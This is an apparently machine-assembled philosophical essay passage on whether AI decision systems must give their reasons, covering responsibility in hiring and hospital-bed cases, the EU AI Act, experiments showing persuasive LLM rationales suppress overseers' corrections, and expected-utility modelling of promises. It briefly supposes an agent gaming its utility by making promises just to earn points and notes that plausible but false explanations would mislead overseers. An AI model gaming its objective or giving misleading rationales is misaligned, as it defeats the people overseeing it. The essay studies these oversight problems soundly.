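They then argue that a person usually has to make the final decision. If the software rejected April automatically, people would be responsible only indirectly, for having built or bought it. That responsibility is hard to assign when several companies are involved. Even careful developers may be unable to foresee a particular biased result, partly because they often lack the data to test for it, such as applicants' sexual orientation. The software might also be the least biased anyone could have built, in which case those who chose it did nothing wrong. If Herbert makes the decision, he is a much clearer candidate for responsibility. The philosophers allow exceptions, such as self-driving cars, which may not have time to hand control to a person and may be so much safer than human drivers that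 a responsibility gap is worth tolerating.

But to be responsible for discriminating, Herbert also needs to know that he is doing it. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, is responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, and his ignorance is not his fault because a trustworthy body has accredited the software. If an explanation cited April's race and gender, he would know at once that he was discriminating. If it cited her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the software rated applicants with similar profiles.

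Herbert most needs the software's reasons when he disagrees with it. Suppose he has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and the software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so that together her strengths count against hiring her. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrules it. When he and the software agree, its recommendation changes nothing. Software that gives no reasons is therefore either pointless or a threat to the responsibility Herbert is there to bear.

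The last step of the argument is that Herbert needs an explanation that gives the software's reasons, because two parties can agree on the facts and still disagree about what they count for. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and both Herbert and the software know this. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the credit for Yale, and also as a reason against April, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who is not scrupulous, agrees that Yale no longer counts but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he learned only that the software would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled the credit for Yale, counted against her, or both. He could learn from a reason explanation which considerations counted for and against her, which ones cancelled or weakened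 others, and how strong they were.

The considerations must be ones the system actually relied on. The four philosophers call them motivating reasons in a loose sense that does not require the system to be aware of anything. They admit that current methods may at best approximate such reasons.

### Doubts about the premises

The incentive to be careful may be weaker than it looks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI systems become more reliable. Modern systems tend to fail rarely and unpredictably. If Herbert's software makes one serious error in a thousand applications and he handles two hundred a year, he could approve everything it recommends and expect to be caught out about once in five years. The argument from justice avoids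 this problem because the rarity of April's case does not weaken her complaint.

Indirect responsibility also may not fail just because nobody could foresee the particular harm, since the drunk driver could not foresee whom he would hit either. Herbert's company differs from the driver in that it may have done nothing wrong in choosing the software. If so, that is a good reason not to blame it. But the company could still agree in advance to answer for the software's errors, which would mean investigating April's complaint, apologising and compensating her. April would then be better placed than Berta, although she still could not point to a person who had wronged her. How much that matters depends on how much blame itself is worth, and people who otherwise agree about the case may disagree about that.

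Putting Herbert in the loop risks making him a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a system he had little control over fails. The four philosophers are trying to prevent this, since on their view Herbert is not responsible if he lacks the relevant knowledge. But an explanation on his screen does not guarantee that he has this knowledge. If he has ninety seconds for each applicant, he may have no real chance to wonder about April's postcode, and his employer could still point out afterwards that the information was there.

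Another objection is that Herbert knows too much to be blameless, because he is aware that such systems can have hidden biases. If he follows the recommendation anyway, he knowingly risks discriminating, like the person who tosses a coin. He could be responsible for taking that risk without being responsible for discriminating. Whether he was wrong to take the risk depends on its size, and good accreditation makes it small. So the claim that Herbert is blameless is most convincing when the software is very unlikely to go wrong.

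The premise about disagreement needs the most repair, because "arbitrary" is too strong. Suppose the company has followed up a hundred earlier disagreements between managers and the software, and the software turned out to be right in seventy. Herbert would have a good reason to defer to it, even without an explanation. However, a manager who relies only on this record will defer every time, so he will catch none of the software's errors and the company could do without him. To do better, he needs a way to tell when the software is wrong, and its reasons are an obvious candidate. On this reading, the premise is the empirical claim that people who can see a system's reasons are better at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones, and experiments can test it.

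### Agents that take too many actions to review

Herbert sees each recommendation before anything happens to an applicant, but people do less in other arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when something unusual happens, and a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. All three roles were designed for classifiers, which give their output to a person, whereas an agent carries out its decisions itself.

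If the research leader's correspondence agent handles forty items an hour, spending a minute on each would leave her twenty minutes of every hour for her own work. She will therefore not look at most of them, and the premise about disagreement does not apply to decisions on which she has formed no view. With nobody in the loop, any responsibility she bears for these decisions is also of the indirect kind that, according to the 2022 argument, is often unobtainable. Taken strictly, the argument implies that a fast agent should not make decisions that could seriously wrong somebody, except under extreme time pressure. That may be the right conclusion for hospital beds, but it would be odd for minor invitations, and the four philosophers do make an exception for very low stakes.

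More of the argument holds when an agent makes similar decisions every day. The trouble with indirect responsibility was that nobody could foresee the harmful result, but such an agent becomes easier to predict if someone studies its record. Suppose the doctor reads fifty of last month's bed allocations, each with the agent's reasons, and finds that the agent counts missed appointments against a patient, which she had never considered. Some patients miss appointments because they cannot afford the journey, so the agent has been putting poorer patients at a disadvantage. She can now foresee this effect, so if she leaves the agent as it is, she is responsible for the next patient who loses a bed this way.

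The reasons serve a different purpose for her than they would for Herbert. The agent has already decided the case, so she uses them to find out what policy she is in effect running. She need only read a sample of them, and can do so after the agent acts, but they must be true, because plausible but false explanations would teach her about a policy that the agent does not follow.

Even true reasons would not be enough. The correspondence agent had a sensible reason for each meeting it declined, and only a count of the refusals would show that it was mostly turning away students. A count, however, might show that patients from one district wait longer for beds without showing what to change. The overseer of a fast agent therefore needs both reasons and counts, but even then she learns from harm that has already occurred. The patients who lost beds before she read the record may have nobody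 to blame, which is the situation the argument was meant to prevent.

An agent can also pass its hardest decisions to a person. The original argument applies in full to those decisions, provided the agent can recognise which ones are hard.

### Accuracy without reasons

Some people think oversight should not require an AI system to give its reasons. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the view that doctors may rely on an opaque system if studies have shown it to be accurate, just as they rely on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, who accept part of this view in *Justifiability and AI* (2026), give the example of paracetamol. People have trusted it for decades, though researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. Such trust comes from clinical trials and from regulators that the public believes are protecting patients. Supporters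 of the view can add that requiring reasons may lead to more deaths if the system that can give them makes more mistakes than the one that cannot.

This is a strong position wherever somebody can check the answers. A later scan may show whether a diagnosis was right, but no later finding could show whether the promise to patient A should have given way to the needs of patient B. The hospital can count deaths, lengths of stay and broken promises, but to combine these into one accuracy score it would have to decide how much a promise is worth, which is the moral question the agent faced. It could instead measure how often the agent agrees with a panel of experienced doctors. That would be useful, but the panel's judgement would then be the standard, and B's family could reasonably ask for the panel's reasons.

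Where accuracy can be measured, someone who cares only about outcomes may still have a reason to want explanations, because outcomes depend on how well the person and the system do together. If a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, an overseer who corrects half of its errors and leaves everything else alone raises the total to 95. If she also overturns a tenth of the correct decisions because the reasons for them strike her as odd, she loses nine and the total falls to 86. Explanations could help her catch errors or lead her to overturn correct decisions. On the accuracy view, then, their value depends on how people use them.

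### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues propose a different alternative, using the example of Tom, a patient who demands to know why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They think he is owed a justification, which consists of normative reasons. It would cover matters such as how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he could expect to live afterwards, and it would have to be compatible with commitments such as excluding race from the decision. These reasons are distinct from the factors that determined the algorithm's ranking. Babic and colleagues argue that those factors usually cannot be identified in complex models, and that the popular tools meant to identify them produce rationalisations.

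They add that understanding a system does not make it acceptable. Suppose a simple, fully transparent algorithm allocates organs on proper medical grounds, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, because its transparency lets people see that it penalizes patients for something medically irrelevant.

Babic and colleagues draw their main analogy from appeal courts. A judge reviewing a trial decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors, not whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They want people to provide the justification because they doubt that moral reasoning can or should be automated. They leave open which moral principles should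 be used and whether a justification should concern the process or its results. In one of their examples, an algorithm for allocating kidneys puts fifty white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of fifty Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. That distribution is hard to defend. If a fair lottery had produced the order, someone could at least try to defend the process, though a lottery seems a poor way to allocate kidneys in ordinary times.

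This seems right about much of what Tom wants. If there are good reasons for his place in the queue, how the algorithm arrived at it may not matter to him. The analogy is less helpful for an overseer. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal court would take notice if the trial judge had accepted a bribe. A bribe is a motivating reason, and it matters partly because a judge who sells one verdict may sell the next. The sports car raises the same difficulty. If the algorithm were opaque and Tom drove a sports car, a hospital official could soundly justify his place in the queue by citing his age and health, and never discover that the car had influenced it.

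Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are refused treatment four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure fails to detect illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say that the verdict depends on *why* the imbalance occurs. Someone therefore has to find out what the measure is responding to. This need not involve a reason explanation for each patient, since an audit that compares the scores with independent examinations might be enough. But the hospital still has to learn something about how the system works, which it cannot do by moral reasoning alone.

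### What explanations do to overseers

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested several kinds of explanation on 72 people, each of whom supervised a simulated firefighting robot. The robot searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. It predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from zero to six, and passed the decision to the participant if the prediction was above a threshold. Participants could also take over any decision or hand one back to the robot.

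Verhagen and colleagues built the predictions with the Rotterdam fire brigade and a survey of 54 people. One decision was whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. When the temperature is above the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, its predicted sensitivity is 6.47 minus 0.05 for every minute left before the building could collapse. Every participant worked with two versions of the robot. With 50 minutes left, the sensitivity is 3.97, so the less autonomous version, with a threshold of 3.5, would hand this decision over, while the more autonomous one, with a threshold of 5.0, would keep it.

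A third of the participants saw only the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. Another third also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The group that saw consequences overrode the robot's allocations significantly more than either other group, mainly to make the decisions themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did this more often as the decisions became more sensitive. Seeing the feature contributions made almost no difference. On a ranking of how far participants went along with the robot, the group that saw them averaged 78, compared with 80 for the group with no additional information and 59 for the group that saw consequences.

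This result is some evidence against the view that overseers need a system's own reasons. The robot's predictions came from simple sums, so the feature contributions accurately described how it reached them, yet they did not prompt people to step in. Information about what was at stake did, and that is closer to the normative reasons that Babic and colleagues recommend. However, the feature contributions explained only why the robot rated a decision as sensitive, not why it would choose one option over another. Herbert would want the second kind of explanation, which nobody in the experiment received. Verhagen and colleagues had also written the descriptions of the consequences by hand in advance, so these did not give the robot's reasons for its choice either.

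More intervention did not clearly mean more control. Verhagen and colleagues also scored each participant's meaningful human control as the lowest of five measures, including understanding of the robot and feelings of moral responsibility. The type of explanation had no significant effect on this score (p = 0.17), but participants scored higher with the less autonomous robot. Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest measure. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed that the two robots differed, although one gave them 71 per cent of the decisions and the other 19 per cent. The type of explanation also did not affect how many victims participants rescued, but most rescued all of them, which left little room for improvement. The participants were mostly in their twenties and early thirties and came from the university and the researchers' personal contacts, and professional firefighters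 might behave differently.

A larger field experiment tested the kind of explanation that language models produce. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 proposals in a competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw only an AI system's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the first version of the research, adds that the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, the model was GPT-4 and the proposals were real submissions on health equity. Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal.

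According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, evaluators who worked alone made the same decision as the model 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for both groups that saw its recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports from the latest version of the research that the rationales made evaluators especially likely to go along with recommendations to reject, including rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales. The researchers call it a productive override when a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, and they found that the rationales suppressed such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

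The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI help did better than the evaluators who worked alone, so the finding that rationales cancel the benefit of AI help is newer than the finding that they add nothing to it. Another limitation is that "correct" means agreement with a panel of four experts, who may have misjudged some unusual proposals.

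*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that varied how persuasive a model's explanations were. None of the versions made people meaningfully more accurate than a bare prediction did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, which Herbert needs to do to pick out the thirty errors.

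These results do not refute the 2022 argument, which calls for explanations that cite what the system relied on. A language model's rationale may instead be written to sound convincing and have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation. But an overseer cannot tell these two kinds of explanation apart by reading them, and if fluent text discourages people from checking, fluent explanations that are true may have that effect too.

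Part of the remedy may be for overseers to judge a case before they see the system's recommendation. Herbert had already read and ranked the applications when he disagreed with the software, so he had his own judgement to compare with its ranking. An overseer who reads the recommendation first may never form one. Recommendations can also change how much evidence a person demands, even when the number of mistakes stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received no recommendations kept to a cautious threshold, while those who received them became readier to say yes and kept shifting their threshold as they watched the system. Okoone suggests that organisations ask reviewers to record an initial assessment before they see the system's answer, and reports that the screening experiment's researchers want to test systems that present the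 reasons on both sides. If an agent acts hundreds of times a day, an overseer could record an initial assessment for only a sample of cases.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

April might be entitled to an explanation even if it did not improve Herbert's decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who use computational systems to exercise power over others must be able to explain how they do so. In his view, power is permissible only if those who hold it have the authority to do so and exercise it by legitimate procedures. Members of the political community must also be able to determine for themselves that these conditions are met, and they cannot do this if the powerful are unable to explain their decisions and the tools they used to make them.

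On this account the duty falls on people and institutions, so a hospital could fulfil it without the agent explaining anything itself. The duty is also owed to people other than the person who lost out. A patient may be too ill to ask why she did not get a bed, but other citizens still have an interest in knowing how a public hospital allocates beds. Lazar's argument limits how far a justification can replace an explanation. Suppose a welfare office stops a family's payments and gives a reason that would justify doing so, when its software had in fact singled out their neighbourhood. The public would then be mistaken about how the office uses its power. An accurate general account of the software's criteria would meet this concern, and it might be easier to provide than the true reasons for every decision.

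### The EU AI Act

European law imposes one duty towards overseers and another towards the people affected. Both apply to the AI Act's high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients and recruitment software like Herbert's.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which is a sensible precaution given the experiments. The article does not require a system to state its reasons for a particular decision. Explanations may help an overseer interpret the output, but a provider could try to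 meet the requirement in other ways.

Under Article 86, a person has a right to an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. So Herbert's company would owe April an account of what the software contributed to her rejection. It is unclear from the wording whether "main elements" means the considerations the software actually weighed or the grounds on which the company is prepared to defend the result. Babic and colleagues would accept the second. On the four philosophers' argument, the explanation should give the first, but Herbert should have it before he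 decides, whereas Article 86 gives it to April afterwards.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 14 is postponed too. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. An applicant in April's position who is rejected before then would have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

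## What an expected-utility calculation keeps of moral reasons

If Herbert's software adds up scores, the "main elements" of its decision about April are some numbers and a sum. The same is true of an agent that maximises expected utility. A designer can put much of what matters morally into the numbers, but an overseer can't always recover it from them. How much she can recover depends partly on what a utility is, which decision theorists disagree about.

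### The formula and the axioms

In symbols, an action whose possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u(x₁) to u(xₙ) has the expected utility

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In the earliest version of the theory, outcomes were sums of money, counted at face value. By that measure, a man with one dollar left may as well bet it on an even chance of ending up with two, even if losing means he can't eat. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes how, in 1738, Daniel Bernoulli instead measured outcomes by the satisfaction money brings, which grows more slowly the richer a person already is. Bernoulli assumed that a given fortune satisfies everyone equally. Later theorists wanted to allow for each person's own values and for outcomes other than money, but people can't find precise utilities by introspection.

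John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got round this in 1944 by starting from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility must be ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0, or 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, again three-quarters of the way up.

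This works only if her preferences are orderly enough to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which are usually stated as four conditions. The wording of the last two follows *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*.

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c.
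- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers a to b and b to c, there is some gamble between a and c that it finds exactly as good as b.
- *Independence*: an outcome that does not depend on the choice between two options should not affect that choice. If the agent prefers keeping the bed for A, it should still prefer this when there is a one-in-ten chance that the ward will close whatever it decides.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent can therefore be represented as if it maximised expected utility, but the theorem does not show that it calculates anything. The theorem also places no limits on what the agent values, so an agent that enjoyed breaking promises could satisfy every axiom.

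The axioms are not morally neutral, though. Completeness rules out what Kozlovski calls reasons underdetermination, in which neither option is better and they are not equally good either. If two options have equal expected utility, the slightest improvement to one patient's prospects decides between them. Independence can conflict with fairness. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a bed and the agent is indifferent about which of them gets it. Independence then requires the agent to be indifferent between giving the bed to either patient directly and tossing a coin. Anyone who thinks that fairness requires the toss will disagree. A designer can accommodate this view by treating "gets the bed after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "gets the bed", with its own utility. Many attempts to fit moral reasons into a utility function likewise describe outcomes more finely.

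### Two readings of utility

Two allocation systems could make the same choice in every possible situation by different methods. One might store a utility for each outcome, calculate each option's expected utility and pick the option with the highest, while the other might consult a long list of rules that doctors wrote and contain no utilities. If their choices satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, the same utility function represents both systems.

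Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading of the theory, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers mostly favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. On the behaviouristic reading, the two systems are equivalent. On the mentalistic reading, only the first system is sure to have utilities, because in that system the number helps produce the choice.

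Suppose an overseer is told that an agent "kept the bed for A because that had the higher expected utility". How much the overseer learns depends on what utility is. If it only summarises the agent's preferences, the overseer learns almost nothing, since the utility is higher because the agent prefers to keep the bed for A. If utility is instead a quantity that guides the choice, the number is part of why the agent acted, and the explanation is a claim about how the agent works that could be false.

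Buchak distinguishes the question of whether utility refers to anything real, such as strength of desire, from the question of whether preferences define utility or only help people discover it. Functionalists think utility is real and that its role in preferences at least partly makes it what it is. This position suits artificial agents quite well, because a system could have an internal state that plays the role of a utility even if no programmer wrote one in. Whether language models have such a state is an empirical question.

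Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents choose, but that decision theory needs the behaviouristic reading when its aim is normative. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, moves closer to the economists' view and argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read preferences behaviourally. An overseer who asks why an agent kept a bed is asking a descriptive question. She can accept the behaviouristic reading, but then she'll have to look for her explanation outside the utilities.

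On that reading, "maximise expected utility" also gives little guidance. Buchak points out that it can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Satisfying the axioms is equivalent only to the second, and an agent could satisfy them while ignoring every promise the hospital has made.

### Three agents and one bed

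Suppose the hospital's agent calculates expected utility. The bed would give patient A a benefit of 6 and patient B a benefit of 8, and the hospital has promised the bed to A. Here are three agents the hospital might have installed.

Agent one counts a broken promise as bad in itself and subtracts 5 for it. Keeping the bed for A scores 6, and giving it to B scores 8 − 5 = 3.

The second agent considers only the hospital's reputation. It puts the chance that people will discover the broken promise at 0.5 and values the resulting loss of trust at −10. Giving the bed to B again scores 3 (8 − 0.5 × 10).

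For agent three, promises are absolute. It compares benefits only between options that break no promise.

All of them keep the bed for A. The table shows what happens when the facts change, with A's score listed before B's.

| | Original case | Discovery is impossible | B's benefit is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one | A (6 against 3) | A (6 against 3) | B (6 against 7) |
| Agent two | A (6 against 3) | B (6 against 8) | B (6 against 7) |
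| Agent three | A | A | A |

When the chance of discovery is 0.5, agents one and two both subtract 5, so they make the same choice whatever the benefits are. If the benefits are 6 and 8, agent two gives the bed to B once that chance falls below 0.2, but the chance does not affect agent one's choice.

Agent one values keeping a promise at 5 points of benefit, and it breaks the promise once B's benefit passes 11. This is not obviously a defect, since most people would break a promise to save a life. But the agent's respect for promises is only as good as the 5-point value that somebody chose for it.

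The designers also had to choose between penalizing broken promises and rewarding kept ones. If they had added 5 for each promise kept, instead of subtracting 5 for each promise broken, the scores would be 11 and 8, and the agent would allocate every bed as agent one does. But if the hospital later let the agent make promises as well, it could gain 5 points by promising a patient a bed he was going to get anyway, so it would make promises just to keep them. Agent one has no such incentive. Only the penalty reflects the duty people have, which is to avoid breaking promises rather than to produce as many kept promises as possible.

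The benefits need a source too. The theorem cannot derive them from each patient's preferences, because it does not fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's article explains, two people can have identical preferences over every lottery even though one would be delighted with the best option and the other finds it only the least bad. When the agent compares A's 6 with B's 8, it relies on a common scale, such as expected years of healthy life, that the hospital adopted for its own reasons.

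### Absolute promises and continuity

Agent three does not maximise expected utility, and no choice of numbers will make it do so. The trouble comes from the continuity axiom.

Suppose a note arrives that appears to release the hospital from its promise to A, but there is a chance p that it is about another patient with the same surname. If A has released the hospital, giving the bed to B breaks no promise and scores 8. If he hasn't, doing so breaks the promise. Agents one and three rank the possible results in the same order. B getting the bed with no promise broken is best, followed by A getting it, and then B getting it in breach of the promise.

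For agent one, acting on the note scores (1 − p) × 8 + p × 3, or 8 − 5p. At p = 0.4 this comes to 6, the value of keeping the bed for A, which gives the point of indifference that continuity requires. Agent three has no such point. It prefers to give the bed to B if the note is certainly genuine, but keeps it for A if there is any chance, even one in a billion, that the note concerns somebody else. It can satisfy the other three axioms by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of breaking a promise and using benefits only to break ties, but it cannot satisfy continuity.

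An infinite penalty would not repair this. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a theorist can recast an absolute constraint against lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If an agent treated promise-breaking the same way, a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a promise would have the same infinite expected loss as the certainty of breaking it. If every option carried some risk of this, all the options would have the same total.

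A large finite penalty does better. If no patient's benefit exceeds 20, an agent that subtracts 1,000 for a broken promise will choose as agent three does whenever the outcomes are certain. But it will act on the note if p is below 0.002, because 8 − 1,000p is then more than 6.

Many people will think this is an improvement. Every hospital record has some chance of being wrong, so agent three would let tiny differences in the risk of a breach decide between patients and would hardly ever consider how much they needed the bed. A defender of absolute promises could reply that the prohibition is on knowingly breaking them, and that risks below some threshold are acceptable. But wherever he sets the threshold, the agent will switch abruptly from clearly preferring B to clearly preferring A as the risk crosses it, and there will still be no gamble to which it is indifferent. So he has to reject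 continuity either way. He may be right to reject it, but anyone who builds an agent to maximise expected utility has already accepted it.

### Turning moral theories into rankings of outcomes

If the outcomes are certain, agent three can still look like a maximiser. In 1993 James Dreier set out a method for building whatever features of an action are relevant under a moral theory into the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". If the prohibition is absolute, a broken promise gets lexical priority, which means that the agent compares outcomes by their broken promises before it looks at anything else. Philosophers call this *consequentialising* a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have mostly done it hoping to find a form of consequentialism without utilitarianism's counterintuitive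 implications.

Dreier's lexical ranking needs two numbers, compared in order, so it gives agent three something to maximise but not a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Showing that a theory can be consequentialised therefore doesn't show that an expected-utility maximiser could follow it.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, counts Dreier and Douglas Portmore among the philosophers who hold that this can be done for every moral theory, or something close to it. If they were right about every theory, consequentialism would exclude nothing, and "maximise the good" would amount to "do what is right". Brown proves that they are not. He sets probabilities aside and defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible outcomes such that, in every choice, the right actions are those with the highest-ranked outcomes available. He then shows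 that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: when two people face the same alternatives, the same ones are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one alternative is right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice in which x is available.

A consequentialist theory clearly meets all three conditions. The proof of the converse builds a ranking from choices between two options, in which y counts as at least as good as x if the theory permits y when x is the only alternative. Since the theory has no dilemmas, it permits at least one option in each pair, so the ranking is complete. Suppose the ranking is not transitive, so that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong and x is right in a choice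 between x and z. By dominance, z is also wrong when all three are available. If y were right in that three-way choice, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, where it is in fact right. So y is wrong too, and the same reasoning shows that x is wrong. Then no option is right, which contradicts the assumption that the theory has no dilemmas, so the ranking is transitive. Agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

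Some ordinary moral views fail these conditions. If breaking a promise is always wrong, there can be dilemmas. When two clerks have promised the last bed to different patients, for example, whatever the agent does is wrong. Dominance excludes theories on which a good enough result is acceptable. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead, the threshold falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, even though the option worth 100 was available both times.

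Agent neutrality excludes the view that people should keep their own promises even when breaking one would prevent others from breaking two. Consequentialisers answer by letting an outcome's value differ from agent to agent, just as all runners in a race aim to win, though each needs a different result to do so. Brown replies that this gives each person something different to maximise, so there is no single good that everyone ought to maximise. He also shows that if one of these agent-relative rankings fits a theory, others fit it equally well, because nobody ever has to choose between an outcome as it is for one person and an outcome as it is for another.

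This limit matters less than the others to someone building a single agent. The hospital's agent needs only its own ranking, and its designer can make it count its own broken promises and ignore everyone else's. A dilemma is more of a practical problem, because the agent must do something with the bed, and a theory on which every option is wrong does not determine which one to choose.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the limits are much tighter. It claims that a successful rewriting must give the same verdicts as the original theory and also be a substantive form of consequentialism, and that even standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be rewritten this way.

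### Same verdicts, different explanations

Even if a theory passes all these tests, one can still doubt that anyone has turned it into a form of consequentialism. Brown imagines hiring someone to paint his red house blue, but the person instead builds a blue house that is otherwise identical and leaves the original red. Similarly, a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as a theory of promises may just be a different theory that happens to agree with it.

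Brown's solution, on the consequentialiser's behalf, is to define "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning things give off. Any theory that has a suitable ranking then counts as consequentialist. Brown openly accepts a drawback of this definition, which is that the consequentialism he discusses is only the claim that right actions and best outcomes always go together, not that the actions are right *because* their outcomes are best.

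Portmore, who wants to consequentialise moral theories, agrees that this leaves something out. He writes in later work, quoted in Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017), that two theories can agree on which acts are right without agreeing on "what makes those acts right". Dreier thinks little is at stake in such cases. Dietrich and List compare the dispute to one about science, where instrumentalists require only that theories fit the observations, while realists also require that the unobservable things in them exist. They side with the realists, at least for anyone who thinks normative reasons matter.

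Dreier's view is stronger than it may seem from the hospital-bed case. Agents one and two agree in the hospital's records but not in every possible case, which is why the difference between them can hurt a patient. Two theories that agreed in every possible case would never lead to different allocations, so an overseer who cared only about where the beds went could choose either. But if she had to tell a patient's family why he lost his bed, she would need to know which theory the agent followed, and she could not find that out from its choices.

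In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) considers killing one person to save five. The consequentialiser says that this is not for the best, and therefore wrong, because killing is worse than letting die. Muñoz argues that this reply undercuts what made consequentialism compelling, which was an outcome-based view of action on which the distinction between killing and letting die collapses. A similar problem seems to arise with hospital beds. Maximising is attractive when all that matters is how the patients fare. Once "the hospital broke its word" is counted as an outcome, with a weight chosen to produce the verdict that a believer in promises would give anyway, the weight needs a defence, which will have to come from what people think about promises.

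### What the total hides

If the doctor sees only the totals, 6 for A and 3 for B, she can't tell whether the 3 comes from agent one, which objects to breaking promises, or agent two, which objects to getting caught.

She also can't tell whether a reason was outweighed or cancelled. If B's benefit is 12, agent one gives him the bed by 7 to 6, and the promise to A has been counted but outweighed. Now suppose B's benefit is only 7 and A has told the hospital to forget the promise. B again gets the bed by 7 to 6, but the only reason against giving it to him was A's own benefit. In the first case the hospital still owes A something, perhaps an apology and the next free bed, while in the second it owes him nothing on account of the promise.

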